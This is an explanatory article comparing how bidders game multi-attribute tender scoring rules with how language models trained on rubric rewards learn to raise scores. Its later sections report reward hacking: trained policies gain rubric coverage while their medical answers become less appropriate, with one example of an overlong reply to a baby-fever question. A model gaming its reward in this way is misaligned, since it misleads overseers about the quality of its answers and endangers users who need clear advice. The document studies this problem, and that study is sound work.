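# How bidders game multi-attribute scoring rules, and what that implies for rubric rewards

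## What a tender scoring rule and a rubric reward have in common

A scoring rule is the published formula a buyer uses to turn a bid's price and quality into one number, and the bid with the best score wins the contract. Public buyers choose builders, cleaners and software suppliers this way, in tenders known as scoring auctions. Since the mid-2020s, developers have trained language models with a very similar formula. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against a rubric, which is a weighted list of written criteria, and the total is the reward that the model is trained to increase. Firms have had decades to learn how to raise their scores in tenders. How far their experience applies to language models depends on how much the two formulas have in common.

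### A tender and a rubric in numbers

Suppose two firms bid for a contract to clean a town's schools for a year. The town scores each bid out of 100. A bid earns one point for every €1,000 its price is below €140,000, up to 40 points. A panel of officials awards the other 60 points by marking three quality criteria.

| Criterion | Points available | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 30 (€110,000) | 18 (€122,000) |
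| Staffing plan | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Supervision and complaints | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Cleaning products | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 69 |

Firm B wins although it charges €12,000 more. Its better staffing and supervision earn it 15 extra points, and its higher price loses it only 12. The cleaning products don't affect the result because both firms get 8 points for them.

The rubric example comes from the medical data set that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues released with *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose). The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because overcorrection has its own risks. The criteria below are shortened from the data set and keep their original weights. The four answers are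 invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
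| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Points | | 16 | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Reward (points ÷ 22) | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

In both tables somebody multiplies marks by weights and adds up. For the tender, with $w_i$ as the points available on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ as the bid's mark on it, from 0 to 1, the score is

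$$S = \sum_i w_i m_i .$$

For the rubric, the verdict $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ met and 0 if not, and the reward is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

The division makes rewards comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length or weights. This version of the formula, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), divides by the sum of the positive weights only, here 22, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The original formula of Gunjal and colleagues divides by the sum of all the weights. Applied literally to this rubric, it would divide by 21 and give a flawless answer slightly more than 1. The problem did not come up in their training runs because they phrased each pitfall as something the answer avoids and gave points for avoiding it.

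Adding up points can represent a buyer's preferences only if the buyer's trade-offs among any of the attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Engel and Wellman (2014) set out this condition in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* and think it rarely holds. Someone buying hard drives, for example, cares more about access time when the drive is large. The condition doesn't obviously hold for the bicarbonate question either. An explanation of why to start with a partial dose is worth more to a doctor if the answer also states the dose, but it earns 4 points either way. Buyers and trainers use sums anyway, mostly because the alternatives are laborious to write down. A fully general rule needs an entry for every combination of criteria, rather than one per criterion.

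### How a scoring auction runs

The buyer publishes the criteria and their weights. British officials, for instance, must state the relative weight of each award criterion in the procurement documents unless price alone decides, according to Procurement Pathway's *Reg. 67 (PCR 2015)*, a government guidance page. Each firm then works out what different levels of quality would cost it, which only that firm knows, and submits a sealed bid before a deadline.

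After the deadline, the officials open the bids and reject any that miss the minimum requirements. They mark the quality of the rest, work out the price points and add the two together. In some tenders the price points also depend on the other firms' bids. The firm with the highest total signs a contract, normally to deliver the quality it offered at the price it bid. The other firms get nothing, however close their scores. Economists also study a version, due to Che in 1993, in which the winner has to match only the second-best score.

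From then on the score has no use. The contract, which may run for years, governs what happens. The town inspects the schools and pays the invoices, and if the cleaners do not turn up, it can complain, withhold money or go to court.

### How a rubric reward trains a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy and the model that checks its answers the training judge. The judge usually checks one criterion at a time. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call and returns a yes or no with a short justification. An answer to the bicarbonate question, which has seven criteria, needs seven verdicts, any of which may be wrong. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such yes-or-no criteria atomic. The judge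 decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, while a tender panel can award partial marks, such as 18 points out of 30.

The reward then goes into a training algorithm, most often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used at larger scale for its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

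$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. For the four bicarbonate answers, the average reward is 0.59 and the advantages are +0.57, −0.76, +1.33 and −1.14. Some versions, including *CoCA* (2026), leave out the division and use the difference from the average.

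The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the words of answers 1 and 3 become more probable and those of answers 2 and 4 less so. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. Training usually limits these changes. In the settings of *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), an update stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by 20% in the favoured direction, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting model. Then the policy answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

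Only differences within the group count, so a criterion that every answer meets has no effect. All four answers apply the bicarbonate formula, and subtracting those 5 points from each would leave the advantages unchanged, just as the cleaning products made no difference to the award. For the same reason, a criterion that no answer in the group meets has no effect, whatever its weight, as *CriPO* (2026) points out.

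The same paper describes a less obvious effect, which also appears in the example. Answers 2, 3 and 4 all use the patient's weight and blood values, which earns 3 points under the rubric. But two of them are poor for other reasons, and the three advantages add up to −0.57, so this round of training pushes the policy away from something the rubric rewards. A tender doesn't have this effect, because losing to Firm B doesn't train Firm A to stop using good cleaning products.

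### Who uses them, and why

Public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Existing law requires them to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They can identify it by price alone or by the best price-quality ratio, which in practice means a scoring rule. Price still dominates, with more than 60% of contracts going to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026) from the campaign group ECOS. That figure can include tenders that used a scoring rule, since the cheapest bid can win those too.

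The Commission's proposal of September 2026 would make the best price-quality ratio the standard method, with at least 30% of the weight on quality, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. The school-cleaning tender, which gives quality 60%, would meet both minimums. According to the press release text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, buyers could still decide on price alone if they explain how they will secure quality by other means, such as minimum requirements. If the proposal is adopted, many more contracts will depend on a formula that adds price points to quality points.

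Developers of language models adopted weighted criteria for a different reason. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but a program cannot check medical advice or an essay. One common substitute is a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but such models tend to give too much weight to length and formatting. Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubrics as a middle way between program checks and preference models. They had stronger models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from reference answers. Each criterion was weighted by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt. They note that a checkable answer is the special case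 of a rubric with one criterion. Similarly, a lowest-price auction is a scoring auction with price as its only criterion.

The best variant in "Rubrics as Rewards" beat a judge that marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That variant gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single mark, rather than computing a weighted sum, and the paper notes that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". The exact weights also didn't seem to matter much. In one comparison on HealthBench, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, and rubrics with them scored 37.2%. The gains are therefore evidence for using rubrics, but only weak evidence for adding up points.

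The sum has nonetheless become the usual choice. *RISE-RL* (2026) computes its reward with the same normalised formula, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that work on rubrics has mostly tried to write better criteria and has barely changed how they are combined. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists exceptions, including methods that learn how to combine the criteria, methods that compare answers in pairs, and methods that do not use GRPO. The comparison with tenders is less useful for understanding these.

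### Gaming, and the response the buyer wants

A buyer publishes weights to influence bids. If Firm A reads that staffing carries 30 points and promises two more cleaners, the rule has worked as intended. Suppose that promise raises its staffing mark from 18 to 27 and its total from 66 to 75. Firm A could perhaps gain the same 9 points by hiring a consultant to rewrite its plan in phrases the panel likes, without adding any cleaners or hours. The total would be 75 either way, but the town's schools would be cleaner only if the firm added the cleaners.

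Gaming means raising the score without raising what the buyer or trainer values. For example, a policy games a rubric if it learns to earn 2 points by telling a doctor that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis when the doctor plainly knows that already. The definition does not require a lie, a broken rule or any intention, because it has to be broad enough to cover a language model. It excludes changes that raise the score a lot but help the buyer only a little, since the buyer is still better off. Those changes are a sign of badly chosen weights.

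Detecting gaming requires a measure of value other than the score. The town can inspect the schools. A trainer can have the same answers graded by a reference judge (a stronger model or a panel that played no part in training). When a policy games its reward, so that the training reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, researchers call it reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, uses three frontier models as its reference panel and distinguishes two sources of the gap between reward and quality. Sometimes the training judge marks a criterion as met when the reference judges mark it as failed. In other cases, even strong judges applying the rubric favor answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse, so the rubric itself is at fault. Similarly, in procurement, a panel can misread a staffing plan, or a tender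 can leave out an important criterion.

### Where a firm and a policy differ

The most obvious difference is money. A firm that offers more cleaners must pay more wages, so it pursues a point only if the point is worth more to it than it costs. A policy has no such expense, and it can double the length of an answer without losing reward unless the trainer adds a length penalty or a limit. The closest equivalent is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which some trainers leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses none in its standard runs. A rubric also has no price criterion, so a manoeuvre that depends on how the buyer pays has no direct counterpart.

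A firm can also decline to bid if the weights favour a rival or the work looks unprofitable, which may leave the buyer with one offer or none. The policy, by contrast, generates as many responses to every prompt as the algorithm samples.

A tender also leads to a contract. A bid is a promise that the buyer scores before any cleaning is done. If the firm breaks the promise, the buyer can terminate the contract or sue, and a firm that expects this has a reason not to promise too much. In the bicarbonate example, the answer is itself the delivered work, so once the judge has scored it, there is nothing left to enforce and no later penalty for the policy. But the judge can examine the finished work, which a tender panel never can.

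A policy in training has far more chances than a bidder to come across a quirk in the scoring, even one worth only a fraction of a point. A firm that bid every week for fifty years would submit 2,600 bids, and for many of them it would learn little beyond whether it had won. A training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 153,600 answers, each with a numerical score.

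The score also affects a firm and a policy differently. When a firm loses, its managers decide what to change, if anything, whereas a policy is changed directly by training on the score. If answers with a certain phrase score above their group's average, the phrase becomes more frequent, without anybody having to work out that it earns points. The policy therefore doesn't need to see the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it gets only the prompt, and in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, the judge consults background material that the policy never sees. Keeping the criteria secret would deprive a firm of most of what it needs to game them, but a policy can still find out by trial what scores well. It can do so only among the answers it happens to sample, though, whereas a firm with the tender documents can work out on paper a bid that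 nobody has ever tried.

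## What a bidder offers when a formula picks the winner

In *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), Yeon-Koo Che showed that if a scoring rule subtracts the price from the quality points, a firm can choose its quality without considering its price or its rivals' bids. It picks the quality that maximises points minus cost, then decides how much profit to ask for.

### Quality first, then profit

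Let the score be $S = wq - p$, where $q$ is quality, $w$ is the number of points per unit of quality, $p$ is the price, and one point is worth one unit of money. Suppose the firm thinks it needs a score of $t$ to win. It must then charge $p = wq - t$, so its profit is

$$p - c(q) = wq - c(q) - t,$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of quality. The target $t$ is only a constant at the end. Whatever score the firm aims for, it does best at the quality that maximises $wq - c(q)$. If it planned any other quality, it could switch to this one, adjust the price to keep the same score, and earn more.

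For example, suppose each unit of quality is worth 10 to the buyer, and $q$ units cost the firm $q^2$. If the weight is also 10, the firm adds quality until another unit would cost as much as it earns in points. That happens when $2q = 10$, so $q = 5$. The quality is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the firm 25, leaving a surplus of 25 that the buyer and firm divide through the price. With a weight of 14, the firm offers $q = 7$. The value is 70, the cost 49 and the surplus 21. The two extra units cost 24 and are worth only 20, but they earn 28 points, so the firm includes them.

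The second step works as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where asking for more profit lowers the chance of winning. Suppose two firms compete under the weight of 10, and the surplus each can generate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25. In equilibrium, each firm asks for half its surplus as profit. A firm that can generate 25 charges 37.50, of which 12.50 is profit. With five firms, it would ask for a fifth and charge 30. It offers $q = 5$ in both cases, so more competition lowers the price but doesn't change the quality.

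Che also found that, under some conditions on costs, the buyer gains by publishing a weight for quality below what quality is worth to it. A high weight gives the firms that are best at quality a larger advantage, and they can keep part of it as profit. So a gap between the published weights and the buyer's values isn't always a mistake.

### Many attributes, one number

Real tenders score several attributes, and one firm may be good at staffing while another is good at software. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, extended the result to this case. They reduce each firm to a single number, its pseudotype:

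$$k(\theta) = \max_Q \left[\phi(Q) - c(Q,\theta)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the list of quality attributes, $\phi(Q)$ is the number of points they earn, and $\theta$ is everything that determines the firm's costs. The pseudotype is the largest value of points minus cost that the firm can achieve. Two firms with the same pseudotype are equally strong competitors, even if their strengths differ, and the tender works like an auction in which each firm has one private number.

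The reduction holds only if price enters the score linearly and firms' costs are statistically independent of one another. It fails, for instance, if the buyer ranks bids by price per unit of quality. A firm with costs of $q^2$ that must match a price of 10 per unit maximises $10q - q^2$ and offers 5 units. If competition forces the price down to 8 per unit, it offers 4. The firm therefore can't choose its quality without considering its rivals. In the model in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (Feffer, 2024), a bidder needs only two averages describing its possible rivals under some scoring rules, but the full distribution of their costs under others.

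Asker and Cantillon also proved that a buyer does better with a scoring auction than by setting minimum quality standards and taking the lowest price, provided the scoring rule matches the buyer's true preferences. They call the surplus in the pseudotype "apparent" because the rule may not match those preferences.

### When paper quality earns points

Suppose the score also counts paper quality, $m$, such as glossy method statements that do nothing for the buyer. Each unit earns 10 points, and $m$ units cost $m^2/4$. The firm adds paper quality until its marginal cost, $m/2$, reaches 10, so it supplies $m = 20$ at a cost of 100. It still supplies $q = 5$, so the surplus falls from 25 to −75.

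| Points per unit of $q$ | Points per unit of $m$ | $q$ | $m$ | Value to buyer | Cost to firm | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 125 | −75 |

The buyer bears this loss, because the firm charges at least 125 for something worth 50 and the buyer normally has to honour the rule it published. A competitor with the same costs could score at most 25 if it left out the paper quality, compared with 125 for the firm that supplies it.

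The rule can also pick the wrong firm. Suppose a competitor is better at the real work, with costs of $q^2/2$, but worse at documents, with costs of $m^2$. It would offer $q = 10$ and $m = 5$, for a true surplus of 25. But its pseudotype is 75, so it loses to the firm with the better documents, whose pseudotype is 125. This buyer would have done better to set a minimum standard of $q = 5$ and award the contract to the lowest bidder.

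The general rule is that effort goes where points are cheap. If attribute $i$ earns $w_i$ points per unit and costs $a_i q_i^2$, the firm supplies

$$q_i = \frac{w_i}{2a_i}$$

and spends $w_i^2/4a_i$ on it. What the attribute is worth to the buyer appears in neither expression. Paper quality costs a quarter as much as real quality for the same quantity, so at equal weights the firm spends four times as much on it. The firm reasons in the same way about how to split its price, if the parts of the price count differently in the score and in the payment.

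Real tenders limit the damage by capping the points on each criterion. If paper quality could earn no more than 50 points, the firm would stop at $m = 5$, spend 6.25 on it and leave a surplus of 18.75. The contract would then be worth signing, even though the buyer would still pay for documents it doesn't need.

### When one mark covers both

If the panel could see $m$ separately, the buyer would simply give it no points. The harder case is a panel that awards one mark for $q + m$, because good documents and good work look alike on paper. The buyer then has a single weight $w$ to set. The firm responds with $q = w/2$ and $m = 2w$, and the surplus is

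$$10\cdot\frac{w}{2} - \frac{w^2}{4} - w^2 = 5w - 1.25w^2 .$$

The best weight is 2, a fifth of what real quality is worth, and it yields a surplus of only 5. Any weight above 4 produces a loss. The buyer should keep the weight low because it can't reward real quality alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion about pay. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their running example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests cover. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

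$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} .$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. The fraction, which depends on the curvature of the worker's costs, is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If an extra hour on tested skills is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 12 an hour, the reward should be 10 − 6 = 4. If more of one kind of effort makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the reward should exceed 10.

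In the paper-quality example, the firm wrote its documents and still delivered $q = 5$. When the documents and the delivered work compete for the same people's time, though, one can displace the other, and this can make any reward harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a job that is worthless without care, where the client can measure the builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. The builder will do some work for a fixed fee and will divide that time as the client asks. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all of that time on punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus. A buyer running a tender can't go that far, since it needs some way to choose a winner, but it can use restrictions in place of rewards, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend where performance is hard to measure.

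Better weights are sometimes enough to prevent gaming, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*. Suppose a student with a limited amount of effort is graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, while an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Gaming raises either mark faster than studying does, but matching one hour of studying on both marks takes two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. A teacher can therefore get the student to study by balancing the weights. If the marks rise in proportion to effort, the test should carry between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. At 70%, an hour of cheating adds 2.1 to the grade and an hour of studying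 adds 2, so the student cheats.

If cheating and copying added 5 instead of 3, the student could replace an hour of studying with 48 minutes of gaming, and no choice of weights would get the student to study. A more complex formula wouldn't help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any reasonable rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum can too. A rule is reasonable in their sense if a better mark never lowers the score and there is always some mark that would raise it if improved. When no weighted sum works, the evaluator has to change what it measures.

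The theorem covers one agent whose abilities the evaluator knows. A tender has several bidders with different abilities, and rules other than weighted sums can do better there, according to the literature review in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022). The number of marks each kind of effort raises also matters. An extra supervisor in the school-cleaning tender might raise both the staffing mark and the complaints mark, as studying does, while a rewritten staffing plan raises only one. If a writing style impressed the panel on every criterion, it would raise more marks than the supervisor, and balancing the weights would no longer protect the town.

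### How people bid in the laboratory

All these results assume that bidders find their best response. *Bidding on price and quality* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 360 people, mostly undergraduates, at Bocconi University in Milan. In each of 15 rounds, participants bid against each other in pairs to supply an imaginary good. A bid with quality $q$ and price $p$ scored $50 + 2q - p$. Quality cost the bidder $q^2/4\theta$, where $\theta$ was a private efficiency rating from 1 to 10. Participants could use an on-screen calculator to see the score, cost and profit of any bid before making it. Each unit of quality was worth about 2.86 to the buyer but earned only 2 points, which is the best linear weight for the buyer if sellers bid as the theory predicts.

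According to the theory, a seller with a rating of 10 should offer 40 units, which cost 40 to supply, and charge 58. A seller with a rating of 5 should offer 20 units and charge 28. Other participants played simpler versions. In two of these, sellers bid only on quality or only on price, with the other fixed. In two more, they chose both but had only two options for one of them.

In the full scoring auction, where sellers chose both price and quality, their scores averaged 14.4% below the prediction. When they bid on quality alone, their scores averaged 4.4% above it. Bids from equally efficient sellers varied 2.7 times as much in the full scoring auction as in the quality-only one, so the less efficient seller won more often. This wasted 6.3% of the attainable surplus, compared with 1.6% in the quality-only auction. In theory, the full scoring auction is best for the buyer. In the experiment,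 the buyer got 62.5% of the attainable surplus from it and 66.5% from the quality-only auction, a difference that could be due to chance. Bidding on price alone was clearly worst for the buyer, as predicted.

Sellers tended to offer more quality than they should have and to raise their prices by even more, so they got both of Che's steps wrong. With practice, they roughly halved the shortfall in the score, to 7.5% over the last five rounds. Camboni and colleagues found similar noise in highway tenders in California, although students in a laboratory may be worse at this than contractors. About 30% of the variation in the quality offered in those tenders remained unexplained after they accounted for the contract and the bidder, compared with 28% in a similar analysis of their experiment.

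To describe the errors, they used a model in which better bids are more likely but never certain. A seller makes bid $b$ with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{U(b)/\mu}}{\sum_{b'} e^{U(b')/\mu}},$$

where $U(b)$ is the bid's expected payoff and $\mu$ measures how error-prone the seller is. The estimates of $\mu$ were higher in all three versions with two choices than in the two with one. The model is only a rough description of the full scoring auction, however. On a scale from random choice to a perfect fit, it reached 38% there and between 73% and 83% in the other versions.

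Whether such errors change who wins depends on the weights. In *Scoring rules in experimental procurement* (Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, 2023), 90 students in Rome bid in groups of five for 11 rounds without feedback. The experimenters assigned each bidder a quality between 0 and 1, and the bidder chose only a discount. The strongest bidder, meaning the one with the highest possible score at zero profit, won 95% of the auctions when quality had two-thirds of the weight and 43% when price did.

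Bids were closer to the theory in the version with more weight on price. But the highest possible scores in that version ranged only from 0.33 to 0.56, compared with 0.25 to 0.67 in the version with more weight on quality, so a small mistake could change the winner. The experimenters assigned the quality, so these results are about only the second of Che's steps. The experiments are evidence that people respond to weights roughly as the theory predicts, with more mistakes when they have more to choose. However, both laboratories designed quality to have real value to the buyer, so nobody could offer quality that existed only on paper.

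### What the theory needs from a policy

A policy's effort can shift toward easily earned points as long as its answers vary and training favours the higher-scoring ones. This can happen even though the policy doesn't weigh points against the effort of earning them.

Where trainers penalise drift from the starting model, the penalty helps determine which points are cheap. If $\beta$ is its strength in the standard form, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives an answer $y$ the probability

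$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model and $R(y)$ its reward. This is almost the formula for the error-prone sellers, with $\beta$ in place of $\mu$. The difference is the factor $\pi_0(y)$, which does the job that cost does for a firm: an answer is expensive if the starting model would rarely have given it. With $\beta = 0.04$, an answer that was originally 100 times rarer than another needs 0.18 more reward to become equally common. On the bicarbonate rubric, that is about 4 of the 22 points. A habit the model already has, such as restating the patient's blood values, costs almost nothing.

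Without the penalty, rare behaviour has no such lasting disadvantage, but it still grows slowly. Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled answers contains some phrase, and the phrase adds $\delta$ to the reward. In the simplest model of training, where one adjustable number controls how often the phrase appears, the push towards it is proportional to $p(1-p)\delta$. A phrase that adds 1 point and appears in half the answers gets about five times the push of an improvement that adds 5 points and appears in 1% of them. If $p$ is zero, there is no push, and a policy may never reach a high-scoring kind of answer if the intermediate kinds score worse.

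Kleinberg and Raghavan's reassuring result is less likely to hold for a policy. Their student studies because effort is limited and an hour of studying raises the score more than an hour of cheating. With unlimited hours, the student would do both. A policy that can lengthen its answers freely is in nearly the same position, because it can state the right dose and still add every phrase the judge rewards. A length limit or penalty restores the trade-off, and balanced weights can then favour the real improvement, provided the policy sometimes produces it.

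## How a strong score on one criterion makes up for failing another

Suppose a third firm, Firm C, bids for the school-cleaning contract. It charges €100,000, which earns all 40 price points, and gets full marks for supervision and cleaning products, worth another 30. It submits no staffing plan, so it gets none of the 30 points for staffing. Its total of 70 beats Firm B's 69, so it wins the contract without having shown the town who will do the cleaning.

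Compensation means that points from one criterion make up for failure on another. Any weighted sum allows it, because the total doesn't show which criteria the points came from. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) point out in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* that even a bid with a quality score of 0% can win if it is cheap enough.

The discount a low-quality bid needs to win depends on the weights. Andreyanov's *Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions* studies Russian tenders from 2011 to 2013 in which price carried either 80% or 55% of the weight. A bid's price score was its percentage discount from the buyer's maximum price, and its quality score ran from 0 to 100. At the 80% weight, a firm with perfect quality that offered no discount scored 20. A firm with no quality points could beat it with any discount above 25%, since 0.8 ×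 25 = 20. At the 55% weight, the firm with no quality points would have needed a discount of about 82%. Wins by firms with no quality points can't have been typical, because the winners' average quality score was between 74 and 95 in all ten groups of contracts.

Buyers often want a strong score on one criterion to make up for a weak score on another. In one of the Russian education tenders, a young firm with over 500 past students earned the same 70 quality points as an old firm with half as many, and either might have taught the course well. This becomes a problem when the weak score is on a criterion that measures something the buyer can't do without.

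A high quality score can also make up for an extremely high price. Stilger and colleagues took 382 real tenders from a Dutch procurement platform, set the weight of quality to 80% and multiplied each winner's price by 50. Under a common formula, which awards price points in proportion to the lowest price divided by the bid's price, the original winner still won 10% of the tenders.

### The shape of the trade-off

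A buyer can limit compensation by changing the shape of the scoring rule. With $q$ for quality, $p$ for price and $w$ for the weight on quality, a linear rule and a log-linear rule are

$$S = wq - p \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = w\log q - \log p .$$

Under the linear rule, a point of quality is always worth the same amount of money, whereas under the log-linear rule, a small percentage change in quality is worth $w$ times that percentage of the price. If $w = 1$, the log-linear rule ranks bids by price per unit of quality. The table gives the price at which a rival would tie with a bid offering a quality of 80 for €100,000.

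| Rival's quality | Linear, €1,000 per point | Price per unit of quality | Log-linear, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €120,000 | €125,000 | €156,250 |
| 40 | €60,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| 20 | €40,000 | €25,000 | €6,250 |
| 0 | €20,000 | none | none |

A rival with zero quality wins under this linear rule if it charges less than €20,000, but it can't win at any positive price under the other two. That protection is narrow, because a rival with a quality of 20 can still win on price per unit of quality if it charges €24,000. If $q$ is a sum of marks, the protection doesn't exclude Firm C either, since the firm still gets half the available quality points despite its missing staffing plan.

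Under a curved rule, equally weighted criteria can be worth different amounts, depending on how many others a bid meets. Stilger and colleagues illustrate this with a tender for office copiers in which price has 70% of the weight and three quality criteria share the rest equally. Under the lowest-price formula, a bid that meets none of the criteria at €180,000 ties with bids that meet one at €210,000, two at €252,000 and all three at €315,000. The first criterion a supplier meets is therefore worth €30,000, the second €42,000 and the third €63,000. Stilger and colleagues consider this unfair to suppliers and prefer formulas with straight trade-offs, as 19 of the 33 they could plot have. A buyer whose criteria reinforce one another might prefer the curve.

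Delaware, Idaho and Oregon use linear rules for various public works, while Alaska, Colorado and Florida use log-linear ones. Andreyanov compared the two designs by estimating firms' costs from their bids in 3,228 Russian tenders and simulating their bids under other rules. Switching from the actual linear rule to price per unit of quality raised expected quality and reduced the expected discount in every group of contracts. For technical design work with an 80% price weight, quality rose by 19% and the discount fell by 47%. For education contracts with a 55% price weight, the changes were only 0.3% and 3%.

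That comparison mixes the effect of the rule's shape with the effect of its weight on quality. When Andreyanov chose the weights so that both designs gave the same expected quality, the linear rule always saved the buyer more money, by between 0.4% and 4%. A buyer who wants better quality on average should therefore raise the weight on quality rather than make the rule nonlinear. But the simulation treats each firm's quality as fixed, which suits criteria such as past experience, and it assumes that the buyer cares only about averages, which an occasional terrible supplier hardly changes. Andreyanov accepts that a risk-averse buyer might do better with the log-linear rule.

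### Minimum levels and fixed prices

A more direct fix is to make essential requirements pass/fail instead of including them in the score. In the copier tender, the buyer set many minimum requirements that carried no points, so that it could work even with machines that scored 0% on quality. With this approach, the buyer first eliminates suppliers that miss a minimum, then ranks the rest by score. Stilger and colleagues accept compensation between criteria in the ranking because only qualified suppliers reach it.

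If the town required at least 15 of the 30 staffing points, Firm C would be disqualified and Firm B would win. If it required 20, Firm A would be disqualified too, and Firm B would have no competition. A minimum also creates a jump in the scoring, since one more point can turn a disqualified bid with a staffing score of 14 into the winner.

A buyer can instead fix the price and let firms compete on quality alone. Andreyanov simulated this as one end of a range of price weights. When price has no weight, every firm charges the maximum and the firm with the best quality wins. A low price can no longer make up for poor work, but the buyer gives up the discounts, which averaged between 13% and 52% for the winners in the actual tenders. The buyer could fix a lower price if it knew how low firms would go. Even with a fixed price, good marks for supervision could make up for a missing staffing plan.

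A rubric reward has no price criterion, so it already resembles a fixed-price competition on quality. But a policy can still make up for a low score on one quality criterion with high scores on others, and it may have 30 criteria to choose from.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how this affects medical advice by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the weighted sum described earlier. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and the training never used. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

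Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. In a repeat of the 4B runs with tests during training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

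The full text of one test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care.

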